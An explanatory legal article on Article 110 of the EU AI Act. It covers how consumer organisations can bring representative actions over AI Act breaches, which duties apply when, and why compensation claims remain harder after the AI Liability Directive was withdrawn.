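# Article 110 of the EU AI Act: collective court actions by consumer organisations

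## What Article 110 says and what it changes

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start to apply in stages. Most of them fall on providers, which develop AI systems or place them on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use them professionally. If a software firm builds a credit-scoring system and a bank uses it to assess loan applicants, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act bans a few practices and imposes its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit scoring.

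Public authorities enforce all this. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, the type of body that also takes unsafe toys off the shelves. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and many of the systems that the models' developers build on them. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The authorities can investigate a company, order it to change a system, and fine it. Fines don't compensate customers, though. Fines collected by the AI Office go into the EU's general budget under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

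Article 110 lets consumer organisations go to court alongside these authorities. It does so in a single sentence, entirely by amending another law, the Representative Actions Directive.

### The Representative Actions Directive

If a company overcharges a million customers by €15 each, it gains €15 million, but no single customer has a sensible reason to sue, because an hour of a lawyer's time costs more than the claim is worth. The preamble to *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2020) lists this mismatch of cost and benefit as one obstacle to individual lawsuits. It adds that people are often unsure of their rights and the available procedures, and that many are reluctant to go to court. A 2009 directive already let consumer bodies seek orders against unlawful practices, but it did little for people who wanted their money back, and some member states had no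 collective procedure for that.

The 2020 Directive requires every member state to have at least one procedure for representative actions, in which an approved body sues a business on behalf of a group of consumers. Depending on the country, the case goes to a court, an administrative authority, or either one.

*Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (EUR-Lex, consolidated text, 2020) defines the approved body, a "qualified entity", as an organisation or public body that represents consumers' interests and that a member state has designated to bring these cases. To sue in another member state, a body must meet common criteria. It must be a solvent non-profit with at least twelve months of public activity in consumer protection, be independent of anyone with a business interest in the lawsuit, and publish its sources of funding. Each member state sets its own criteria for domestic cases. The qualified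 entity is the claimant and runs the case.

The defendant is always a "trader", meaning a person or company, including a publicly owned one, acting for business purposes. The action protects only consumers, so the Directive doesn't cover a freelance designer whose work software fails, even if it covers thousands of private users affected by the same fault.

A qualified entity can ask for two kinds of measure. The first, an injunctive measure, is an order to stop or prohibit a practice. The order can be provisional, while the case is pending, or definitive, once the court has found an infringement. According to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Consumer protection*, either type of order can also block an imminent practice. An order can also require a trader to act. The legislators give the example of a trader having to give consumers legally required information that it had left out.

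To obtain an injunctive measure, a qualified entity does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the trader acted intentionally or carelessly, and no consumer has to sign up. National law may require the entity to consult the trader first, but it can sue if the practice continues two weeks after the request for consultation.

A redress measure gives consumers compensation, a repair or replacement, a lower price, a refund, or an end to their contract. Each member state must decide how consumers show whether they want to be part of the case. Some systems include only those who opt in, while others include everyone who does not opt out. Consumers who live in another country must always opt in. The entity does not need an earlier ruling that the trader broke the law, and member states may let it seek an injunction and redress in one action.

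Under the definition of redress, the court can order these remedies only "as appropriate and as available under Union or national law". This limit is important for AI because the Directive only provides a way to claim a remedy collectively, and another law has to provide the remedy itself.

### One more item on a list

The Directive covers only infringements of the EU laws listed in its Annex I, and only where those infringements harm or may harm the collective interests of consumers. The long list includes laws on package travel and air passenger rights, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's main privacy law, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

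Article 110 only adds the AI Act to the list of laws in Annex I of the Directive. The wording on the European Commission's *Article 110* page is "the following point is added", followed by the AI Act's full title and publication reference. No other text in the Directive has to change, because its rules on standing, orders and redress all refer to whichever laws the Annex lists.

The entry covers the whole AI Act. Many other entries are narrower. For the EU's e-commerce directive, the Annex lists only Articles 5 to 7, 10 and 11, and for the medical devices regulation, only one chapter. According to the Directive's preamble, the Annex should list only the consumer provisions of a law that also deals with other things, although the structure of some laws makes this impractical. The Directive covers a listed law's provisions only to the extent that they protect consumers' interests. Much of the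 AI Act concerns public authorities, testing bodies and the Commission's powers, so listing the whole Act leaves courts to work out which articles the Directive covers.

The listing changes who can take a breach of the AI Act to court. EU law now obliges member states to let consumer organisations bring cases on the ground that a company has broken the Act, which it did not do before. The listing creates no new duty for companies, so a company whose chatbot complied with the Act the day before Article 110 took effect still complied the day after. Nor does it create a right to money, because the Directive leaves existing rules on contractual and non-contractual remedies as they are, and the AI Act itself contains no general right to compensation for people harmed by a breach.

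Consumer organisations could already use the Directive against much AI-related conduct if they could describe it as a breach of another law in the Annex. For example, misusing personal data to train a system might breach the GDPR, and a company that lied about what its system can do might breach the directive on unfair commercial practices. Member states could also extend their own procedures to laws outside the Annex. Article 110 matters most where the AI Act requires something that older consumer law does not, or where a breach of that law would be harder to prove.

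### What individuals can do alone

The AI Act itself gives individuals two routes, and the Omnibus left both unchanged. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but it does not have to open a case against the company, and Article 85 gives it no power to award the complainant anything.

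Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on output from certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A person who believes that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful account of the part the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. For example, someone refused a loan after automated scoring could ask for this explanation. The right covers the uses in the Act's list of sensitive areas, except critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The rules that classify those uses as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so Article 86 will have little effect before then.

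A complaint goes to an authority with its own priorities and limited staff. A person who gets an explanation may learn that the decision was wrong, but then needs another law to do anything about it. Neither route lets a claimant ask a judge to order the company to stop. In a representative action, the qualified entity decides what to ask for, and the court has to rule on the claim if it is admissible.

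The routes can be combined. A consumer organisation can also complain under Article 85, which costs far less than a lawsuit. If a bank refused every request for an explanation, it would breach Article 86, and a qualified entity could argue for a court order against the refusals.

### Where the clause came from

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, did not amend the Representative Actions Directive. It was mostly a product-safety law, with duties for companies and powers for authorities, and it gave people affected by AI systems no right to complain. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted amendments that added a right to complain, a right to an explanation and the new entry in Annex I of the Directive. Parliament also wanted a right to go to court against a national supervisory authority, for instance one that failed to deal with a complaint. The final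 text, negotiated with the member states' governments, kept the first three additions but not the right to go to court against an authority.

In the preamble to the 2020 Directive, the legislators had told their successors to consider amending Annex I each time they adopted a new law relevant to consumers' collective interests. Article 110, which adds the AI Act to that annex, was in place by April 2024, in the corrected draft reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 110* page. The Act was published in the Official Journal that July.

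A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, was still pending at that point. The Commission had proposed it in 2022 to make fault-based damages claims over AI easier to prove. According to Better Regulation, Article 6 of the proposal would have added the directive to the same Annex I list. Legislators in 2024 could therefore expect consumer organisations to be able to bring these easier claims as collective actions. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

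Because of hasty EU drafting, the AI Act's entry in the Annex has the number 68, which the Digital Services Act already had. The Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data from connected devices, had the same problem, and the Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2024) contains a correction changing its number to 69. The duplicate number should have no legal effect, since the Directive applies to everything listed in the Annex, regardless of numbering.

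### When it took effect

Article 110 has applied since 27 July 2026. Many guides still give 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which covered Article 110 until the Omnibus added a separate line to the timetable: "Articles 102 to 110 shall apply from 27 July 2026." FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also gives 27 July. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, dates its current consolidated version of the Directive 2 August 2026, but consolidated versions are for documentation and have no legal force.

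The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes, three days after its publication. Its preamble says the quick start was meant to have the amendments in place before the Act's general starting date, but does not explain why Articles 102 to 110 were brought forward. All nine of these articles amend other EU laws, and Article 108 amends the regulation on civil aviation, which the Omnibus also corrects. This is only a guess, but someone may have wanted the two sets of aviation changes to start together and moved the whole block, including Article 110, for reasons unrelated to consumers.

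A gap of six days makes almost no practical difference, but a longer one could. The AI Act's first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, so for almost eighteen months a company could breach them while the Act was not yet on the list. Article 110 has no transitional rule that settles whether a qualified entity can now sue over a breach from that period. The Directive covers infringements that ended before the case began, and its procedures apply to any action brought since 25 June 2023. Article 110 also did not change the prohibitions, which bound companies even when consumer organisations could not yet sue. A trader would answer that the breach was outside the Directive when it happened. The qualified entity's argument looks stronger, particularly if it asks only for an order against repeating the practice, because such an order concerns future conduct. The trader's objection would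 carry more weight against a claim for redress over the same months.

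## Which breaches a consumer organisation can ask a court to stop

A qualified entity can take a breach of the AI Act to court only if the breach falls under Article 2(1) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020). Article 2(1) covers traders' infringements of the laws in Annex I where they "harm or may harm the collective interests of consumers". Because a breach must meet every one of these conditions, a company or public body can clearly break the AI Act without a consumer organisation being able to bring an action against it.

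### The test in Article 2(1)

An infringement can be an act or an omission, so failing to give a required warning counts, as does giving a false one. The AI Act is a regulation and binds companies directly, so the qualified entity can rely on the Act's own wording. If the Act were a directive, the entity would usually have to rely on the national law implementing it.

A defendant is a trader if it acts for business purposes, even through someone else. A shop therefore can't avoid a lawsuit by having an agency run its customer service, and a state-owned bank that lends to households is a trader too.

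As the whole AI Act is on the list, courts must decide which of its provisions protect consumers. According to the preamble, it doesn't matter whether a listed law calls these people consumers, users, data subjects or something else. That helps because the AI Act's usual terms are "natural persons" and "affected persons". The ban on manipulative AI plainly protects consumers, while the duty to support AI literacy among a company's own staff does so only indirectly. A court could reasonably decide either way on the duty to prepare technical documentation for high-risk systems. Providers prepare it for authorities and testing bodies, and consumers never see it, but its purpose is to let someone check that the system is safe for the people it affects.

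A consumer is a natural person acting for purposes outside their trade, business, craft or profession. "Collective interests" means the general interest of consumers and, particularly in claims for redress, the interests of a group of them. A breach that harms or may harm the general interest is enough for an injunction. A fault in software that handles every customer's file would normally qualify, while one clerk's mistake with one customer's file normally would not.

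### Which duties apply now

A court cannot find an infringement of a duty that does not yet apply. Most of the dates below come from the AI Act's timetable as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Duties under the AI Act | Apply from | Can a company breach them on 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, such as manipulative AI and social scoring (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
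| Prohibitions on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models (Chapter V) | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | Yes, for newer models |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | Yes |
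| High-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring (Annex III to the Act) | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I to the Act) | 2 August 2028 | No |

The original Act set the dates for general-purpose models, and the Omnibus left them alone.

Many high-risk systems will stay outside the rules even after those dates. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market on the relevant date becomes subject to the Act's high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus preamble, if one unit was lawfully on the market by that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A provider therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and change little afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the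 design does not change.

### What the court can order

If a qualified entity asks for a provisional order under Article 8 of the Directive, the court should, where appropriate, deal with the request in a summary procedure. The preamble mentions using such orders against practices that have not started yet but could cause serious or irreversible harm.

National law may also allow the court to declare that the practice was unlawful, or to make the trader publish the decision or a correction. The trader normally has to tell affected consumers about a final order at its own expense. Member states must also provide penalties for traders that ignore an order, and these can include fines.

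Evidence is particularly hard to obtain in AI cases because the provider holds the test results and design records. Under Article 18 of the Representative Actions Directive, the qualified entity must first present enough reasonably available evidence to support the action. It can then ask the court to order the defendant or a third party to disclose more, within the limits of proportionality and confidentiality. Companies will no doubt argue that their models and training data are trade secrets.

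Since the qualified entity need not prove loss, intent or negligence, a provider can't defend itself by showing that nobody intended or expected its system to behave as it did. But the entity must still prove every element of the breach, and some AI Act duties contain elements that resemble harm or fault. For example, the ban on manipulative AI applies only if a decision the system distorts causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An entity that invokes this ban therefore needs evidence of actual or likely harm, although it need not show that any particular customer suffered it. Breaches of transparency duties are much easier to prove, since the missing notice is itself the breach.

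### Five cases

Suppose an online shop's chatbot uses the name Anna and never discloses that it is an AI system. Article 50 requires providers to design such systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, the shoppers are consumers, and every visitor meets the same chatbot. Few of them will have lost any money, which would defeat a claim for compensation but doesn't matter for an injunction. Choosing the defendant is harder, because the duty falls on the provider. The shop is the provider if it commissioned the chatbot and put it into service under its own name. If it only uses another firm's product, it is a deployer, and a claim against it for switching off the notice would probably be stronger under the directive on unfair commercial practices.

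Apps that undress people in photographs have been illegal under the AI Act for four days. The ban applies to a provider if making such images is the app's purpose. It also applies if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, so it can cover general image generators. A qualified entity could test an app on photographs of its own staff, with their permission, and show the court that the app never checked for consent. It could not safely run the equivalent test for child sexual abuse material without a defence under national criminal law.

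The victims are the people in the pictures, who may never have used the app, so a defendant could credibly argue that they are not consumers. The definition of a consumer covers someone who "acts" for private purposes, and a woman whose neighbour uploads her holiday photo has not acted towards the app's maker. But the definition does not require a contract, and the preamble includes data subjects among the people whom listed laws may protect. Given the purpose of the ban, most courts would probably accept the case. Victims can also rely individually on national rights to privacy, dignity and their own image, which the Omnibus preserves.

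Credit scoring fits the Directive well because someone who applies for a loan to buy a family car is a consumer, and the bank and its software supplier are both traders. However, a qualified entity could seek an order against a scoring system over, for instance, badly unrepresentative training data only from 2 December 2027, and only if the system is not an older one exempt under Article 111(2). Until then, it would have to use the GDPR or the consumer credit rules, which are also listed in Annex I to the Directive, or show that the scoring already breaches the AI Act's ban on social scoring. That ban could apply if a lender marked people down for social behaviour unrelated to credit.

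Job applicants are probably outside the Directive, which is a bigger obstacle to an action over a hiring tool than the delay until December 2027. The Directive defines a consumer as someone acting for purposes outside their profession, and a person looking for work as an accountant is acting for purposes related to one. A school leaver applying for a first job could argue that they have no profession yet, but a court is unlikely to accept this, because it would give a beginner more protection than an experienced applicant rejected by the same software. Employees have the same difficulty with the ban on emotion recognition at work, although that ban has applied since February 2025.

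When a welfare authority uses AI to select benefit claims for fraud checks, the claimants could count as consumers because they are acting privately. The authority is not a trader, because it is carrying out a public task, but the company that sold it the software is. Once the high-risk duties apply, a qualified entity could try to stop that company from supplying a non-compliant system, but it could not use the Directive to stop the authority from using it. Claimants would have to challenge the authority through whatever administrative procedures national law gives them.

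### Whether public enforcement excludes a lawsuit

A defendant may argue, with some support from the wording, that only public authorities can enforce the AI Act. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office is "exclusively competent for the supervision and enforcement" of the Act for many systems that a model's developer builds on its own model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission also has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. Since the Directive is "without prejudice" to the laws in Annex I, a company such as OpenAI or Google could say that adding the Act to that annex left this exclusivity intact.

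The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a similar argument about data protection in *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited v Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände* (2022), case C-319/20. The federation of German consumer organisations had sought an injunction over free third-party games on Facebook, whose makers obtained users' personal data. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Court of Justice of the European Union rules that Germany's consumer protection*, the German court asked whether consumer bodies could still sue over privacy infringements or whether the GDPR had left these to supervisory authorities. The EU Court held that the GDPR allows national laws under which consumer associations can sue, even without a mandate from any user and without showing that a specific person's rights were infringed, as long as the data processing could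 affect the rights of identifiable people.

The same dispute returned as case C-757/22, on whether the federation could sue because Facebook had not properly informed users about the purpose of the data processing. The GDPR lets associations act over infringements that occur "as a result of the processing", and ICLR (2024), a publisher of law reports, describes the issue as whether a failure to inform fits those words. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Meta Platforms Ireland (Action représentative)* (2024) that it does. The case began in 2012, according to heise online's *ECJ*, so the federation's action for an injunction had taken twelve years to reach this point.

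The central idea carries over well to the AI Act: a consumer organisation can go to court to protect the public alongside a regulator, without waiting for an individual victim. The second ruling is also a useful parallel for Article 50, since failing to give a required notice about AI likewise breaches a duty to inform. The AI Act is even more favourable to consumer organisations on one point, because the GDPR only permits member states to allow actions without a mandate, whereas the Directive requires them to allow injunction actions over the laws in its Annex.

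The parallel has limits. The GDPR contains an express rule on actions by associations and a long list of individual rights, while the AI Act consists mainly of duties for companies. A qualified entity may therefore have to show, article by article, that the duty protects consumers. According to Verfassungsblog's *GDPR Collective Litigation Against Facebook* (2022), the 2022 judgment also left open how the GDPR's rule fits with the Directive. Neither judgment dealt with a clause that makes one EU office "exclusively competent".

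The exclusivity clause probably does not exclude courts. The Omnibus preamble describes it as dividing work between the AI Office and national authorities, with exceptions for areas such as financial services that already have a specialised supervisor. The legislators also put the entire AI Act on the Directive's list, with no exception for general-purpose models. If the clause blocked civil actions, the listing would have no effect for some of the AI systems that consumers use most, and it would be strange for the legislators not to mention this.

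The requirement that a provision protect consumers may be the bigger obstacle to enforcing the duties on general-purpose models themselves. Much of the required documentation is for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, and the copyright rules protect authors and other rightsholders. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which applies to the most capable models, more plausibly protects the public, including consumers. But a judge would have to decide whether a developer had done enough about, say, the risk of cyberattacks, and few national courts would want to decide that before the AI Office had.

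A court and the AI Office could also disagree. The Omnibus lets the Office accept binding commitments from a company and close the case. If a qualified entity then asked a national court to ban the same practice, the judge would be reluctant to contradict an EU decision and could refer the question to the Court of Justice. The entity would do better to sue over something the commitments did not cover.

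### Breaches that ended before Article 110 applied

A company that stopped using a manipulative sales bot in early 2026, before Article 110 applied, may still face an action over it. The legislators included infringements that have already ceased in order to prevent a repetition, establish that the practice was unlawful, and help consumers obtain redress. If national law provides for declarations, a court could declare a past practice unlawful.

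The Directive's transitional rules also favour the qualified entity. They generally depend on the date of the lawsuit, but the rule that pauses time limits for redress claims depends on the date of the infringement. The legislators evidently knew how to exclude older infringements when they wanted to. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because these rules concern the Directive's start in 2023, not later additions to the Annex. Still, courts are normally more willing to apply new procedural rules to old facts than to apply new duties to them. An order against repetition would need some sign that the practice might return.

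These rules do not cover conduct that was lawful when it happened. For example, an undressing app that closed in November 2026 did not breach the ban that began in December.

### People harmed as a group but not as consumers

The hiring and welfare cases illustrate a broader criticism. The AI Act repeatedly refers to risks to "groups of persons", but it has no collective procedure of its own, and the Directive protects members of those groups only as consumers. The GDPR protects identifiable people whose data is processed. AI can also create new groups, such as people whom a model predicts will respond to gambling adverts. The members may not know that the group exists, and a company can use it to target them even if the model's designers never identified them. Critics argue that neither the Directive nor the GDPR may protect such people, and that individual claims don't capture the harm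 they suffer as a group.

Some proposed remedies would make existing kinds of lawsuit easier by including consumers unless they opt out, accepting online expressions of support as proof that an organisation represents people, and grouping claimants by the seriousness of their loss. Another would have AI authorities prioritise complaints from organisations that defend affected groups. The most far-reaching would create an explicit right to represent persons or groups harmed by high-risk AI, and let bodies such as trade unions and civil rights organisations sue for people who are not consumers.

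A qualified entity can already seek an injunction in the general interest of consumers without naming any of them. If a gambling site illegally used AI to exploit people in a desperate financial situation, an order to stop would protect all of them, including those who never learned that the site had targeted them. Hidden group membership is a far bigger obstacle to compensation, because a court can't easily send money to people nobody can identify. If a practice breaks no law, a new right to sue would not help.

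The reply doesn't work for job applicants, employees and small business owners, or for benefit claimants who want to stop the authority itself. The Directive excludes them because of who they are or whom they want to sue, even if they are easy to identify. Extending the right to sue to other representative bodies would address this directly, and member states can already do so under national law. The next obvious occasion to consider it at EU level is the Commission's evaluation of the Directive, including its scope, which is due no sooner than 26 June 2028. By then, the rules for high-risk hiring tools should have applied for about half a year.

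## Why compensation is harder, and what the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have changed

An order to stop an unlawful AI practice doesn't get consumers their money back. A redress measure can, but Articles 2(2) and 9(1) of the Representative Actions Directive leave the remedy to other laws, so a qualified entity must find a law that entitles consumers to compensation.

The AI Act has no damages clause. Sierek's *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis?* contrasts it with the GDPR, whose Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for harm from any breach, and with the Digital Services Act, which lets users claim it under national law. The European Commission recognised this gap in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an updated draft of the AI Liability Directive. The preamble says the AI Act's checks and penalties serve to prevent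 damage and "do not provide for compensation of the injured person".

A claim for compensation must rest on a law other than the AI Act. A customer whose AI app lacks a promised feature can rely on contract law. Since 2022, the directive on unfair commercial practices has required member states to offer consumers remedies, including compensation, for misleading or aggressive selling. The GDPR helps only if the harm comes from the processing of personal data, as *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) points out. Product liability law covers injuries and some damage to property. Other claims fall under national tort law, the general law on compensation for wrongful harm, which usually requires proof of fault.

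Once a qualified entity has a legal basis, a collective claim saves consumers a lot of work. Under Article 9, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, they receive the remedy without suing separately, and the court can describe the group instead of naming each member. Nobody can collect twice for the same claim. National law sets a deadline for consumers to benefit from the remedy and may decide what happens to unclaimed money. The entity and the trader can also settle, but a court or authority must review the settlement. If approved, it binds them and the consumers concerned.

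### Can a breach of the AI Act support a tort claim?

Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, anyone who culpably breaks a law intended to protect others must compensate them. If an AI Act duty counts as a protective law, a consumer can use it to claim for pure financial loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. German tort law otherwise compensates such losses only in limited circumstances. Whether a duty counts also depends on EU law, because national courts must make EU rules effective, but two rulings on other product laws support different answers.

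In 2008, Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants that the French manufacturer had filled with industrial silicone. She had them removed in 2012. The manufacturer was insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the German testing body that had assessed the manufacturer's quality system. TÜV had visited the manufacturer eight times, always by appointment, and had never inspected its business records. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), case C-219/15, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the testing body's role was to protect patients, but that this did not in itself give patients a right to compensation under EU law. National law decides whether the testing body is liable, but it may not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible to win.

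The buyer of a Mercedes diesel had more success with a claim over software that reduced exhaust gas recirculation below a certain outside temperature, which increased the car's emissions. EU law required the manufacturer to give each buyer a certificate stating that the car complied with the rules, and the Court held that this created a "direct link" between manufacturer and buyer. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-100/21* (2023) therefore requires member states to give such buyers a right to compensation from the manufacturer if an unlawful device caused them damage. Member states can set the details and may deduct the benefit of having used the car, as long as buyers can still get adequate compensation.

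The CJEU returned to the subject in a Volkswagen case, *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 1 August 2025* (2025). Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets right to compensation* reports that an authority's approval of a vehicle does not free the manufacturer from liability for an unlawful device. By analogy, a certificate from a testing body would not be a complete defence for an AI provider.

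Parts of the AI Act resemble each case. The provider of a high-risk system must draw up a declaration of conformity and keep it for the authorities, but doesn't have to give it to consumers, so the direct link from the Mercedes case is missing. Article 50 fits that case better because it requires companies to tell people directly that they are dealing with AI.

Sierek argues that the rulings are compatible. On this view, a rule's protective purpose does not by itself require member states to provide for damages. They must do so only if EU law would otherwise be ineffective. That is likely if authorities struggle to detect breaches, or if the rule governs how private parties must treat one another. Sierek concludes that many breaches of the AI Act must lead to compensation, including breaches of the prohibitions in Article 5, the transparency duties in Article 50 and several duties of deployers.

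National law still determines who can claim. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to use properly. A deployer could claim under its contract with the provider, but Sierek would not let third parties claim for pure financial loss, because the provider could not foresee how many there would be. Most German commentators disagree and treat Article 13 as a protective law. Sierek worries that companies facing unlimited claims under unclear rules would abandon lawful products as well.

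Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* also supports private claims, but for breaches of the copyright-related duties on general-purpose models. It argues that authorities can't check every breach and that a right to complain doesn't increase their capacity. The claimants would be authors and other rightsholders, so the argument helps consumers only by analogy. The paper also concedes that the Court has set no clear criteria.

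Articles 5 and 50 are probably the best basis for a consumer compensation claim, although a missing AI notice will rarely cost anyone money. Neither the Schmitt nor the Mercedes ruling concerned the AI Act. A qualified entity would be unwise to base a large compensation claim on the Act alone until the Court settles whether a breach of it can entitle consumers to compensation.

### What the proposal would have changed

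Even a claimant with a good basis in tort law has to prove fault, damage and a causal link. When an AI system is involved, the claimant must show both that the company's fault influenced the system's output and that the output caused the damage. The first can be very hard to prove from outside the company. The AI Liability Directive would have eased that problem without creating a new right to compensation. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* explains that the directive left the core elements of fault-based liability to national law.

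Article 3 of the proposed directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, would have let courts order providers and deployers to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. People could have requested an order before suing if the company had refused their own request for the evidence and they could show that their claim was plausible. Courts would have limited disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, and protected trade secrets. If a defendant in a damages case ignored an order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

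Under Article 4, the court would have presumed that the defendant's fault had influenced the AI system's output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The claimant would first have had to show that the defendant had broken a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred, and that the output had caused that damage. It would also have had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.

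Suppose a bank feeds irrelevant data into a credit-scoring system and refuses a loan to a customer with a low score. The customer would have had to prove that the data was irrelevant and that the score led to the refusal and a loss. The court could then have presumed that the irrelevant data had lowered the score. The bank could have rebutted the presumption by showing that the score would have been the same without the data.

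For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise. For other systems, it would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The preamble also excluded damage caused by a human decision when the AI system had only provided information or advice. A bank whose staff make the final lending decision would surely have relied on that exclusion.

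The proposal covered more defendants and losses than product liability law does. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI Liability*, a claimant could have sued anyone whose fault had influenced the AI system, for any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination and breaches of privacy. The proposal also let someone sue on behalf of a group of injured people. Because it would have been added to Annex I, a qualified entity could have used both the presumption and the disclosure rules in a representative action.

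### The withdrawal

On 11 February 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* reports that the formal notice appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025.

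Governments had never shown much enthusiasm for the directive. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, some questioned the need for it when the EU was already extending product liability to software. The European Parliament's consumer protection committee called it "premature and unnecessary" in May 2025 and recommended rejecting it, according to Parliament's *AI liability directive*. But Axel Voss, who was leading Parliament's work on the directive, wanted to continue.

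Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave two reasons for the withdrawal, according to Euronews (2025). She said that the EU should implement the AI Act before proposing more rules, and that member states would apply a directive differently, whereas a regulation binds them all in the same way. The second reason is a weak argument for having no law at all, because without the directive claimants face 27 national systems that don't share its minimum rules. Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, similarly told Euronews (2025) that the proposal was light legislation that could set a common minimum standard. He expected some governments to ignore mere recommendations.

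Some lawmakers suspected American pressure, because the Commission announced the withdrawal just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised EU regulation at a summit in Paris. Tiemo Wölken, a member of the European Parliament, sued for access to the Commission's documents, according to Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*. But the proposal was already in difficulty before the summit, so any such pressure may have made little difference.

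In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone defends the proposal but criticises vague tests such as "excessively difficult". She also calls the exclusion for human decisions a serious weakness, because people often follow a system's recommendation without checking it. Courts could have narrowed the exclusion by drawing on an earlier CJEU ruling about the German credit-scoring company Schufa. Frattone concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses, because victims lost better access to evidence, while companies would have needed advice on each country's tort law even under the directive.

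The withdrawal probably hasn't yet prevented consumers from winning a case. Parliament had planned its plenary vote for February 2026, and negotiations with governments would have followed. Member states would then have had two years to adopt national rules, which would have covered only damage that occurred afterwards. Consumers could therefore hardly have used the directive before 2028.

### What consumer organisations can still use

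The disclosure rule in Article 18 of the Representative Actions Directive still applies, and it covers more AI systems than the withdrawn rule, which was limited to high-risk ones. A qualified entity suing over an ordinary chatbot can ask the court to order disclosure of test results and conversation logs. But Article 18 has no separate procedure for people still deciding whether to sue. Member states must provide penalties for companies that refuse to comply, but the Directive does not require courts to presume that those companies broke the law. Defendants can also request evidence from the entity.

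Under Article 15, a final decision on whether a trader broke the law can serve as evidence in later redress cases over the same practice, even in another member state. An entity could therefore seek an injunction first, without proving loss or fault, and then use the ruling to support a claim for money. The earlier ruling doesn't bind the second court, which evaluates it under national law. A trader can rely on a favourable ruling in the same way. Article 15 covers decisions by courts and administrative authorities "of any Member State", so on that wording it doesn't cover a decision by the Commission's AI Office.

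When an organisation sues in two stages, consumers' claims could expire before the second case begins. Article 16 prevents this by requiring member states to pause or restart the time limits for the consumers concerned while an injunction or redress case is pending.

National courts may also ease the burden of proof. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) draws on *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15), a CJEU case about a vaccine, to argue that EU law might sometimes require courts to infer facts when direct evidence is unavailable. Such inferences could partly replace the withdrawn presumption, but a claimant would have to persuade each court to draw them.

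### The new Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states must adopt it by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. It doesn't mention software, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software supplied without a physical product.

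The new directive covers property damage, data loss and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It excludes pure financial loss and violations of personality rights, such as privacy or dignity, according to Verfassungsblog. It also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. Manufacturers can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time.

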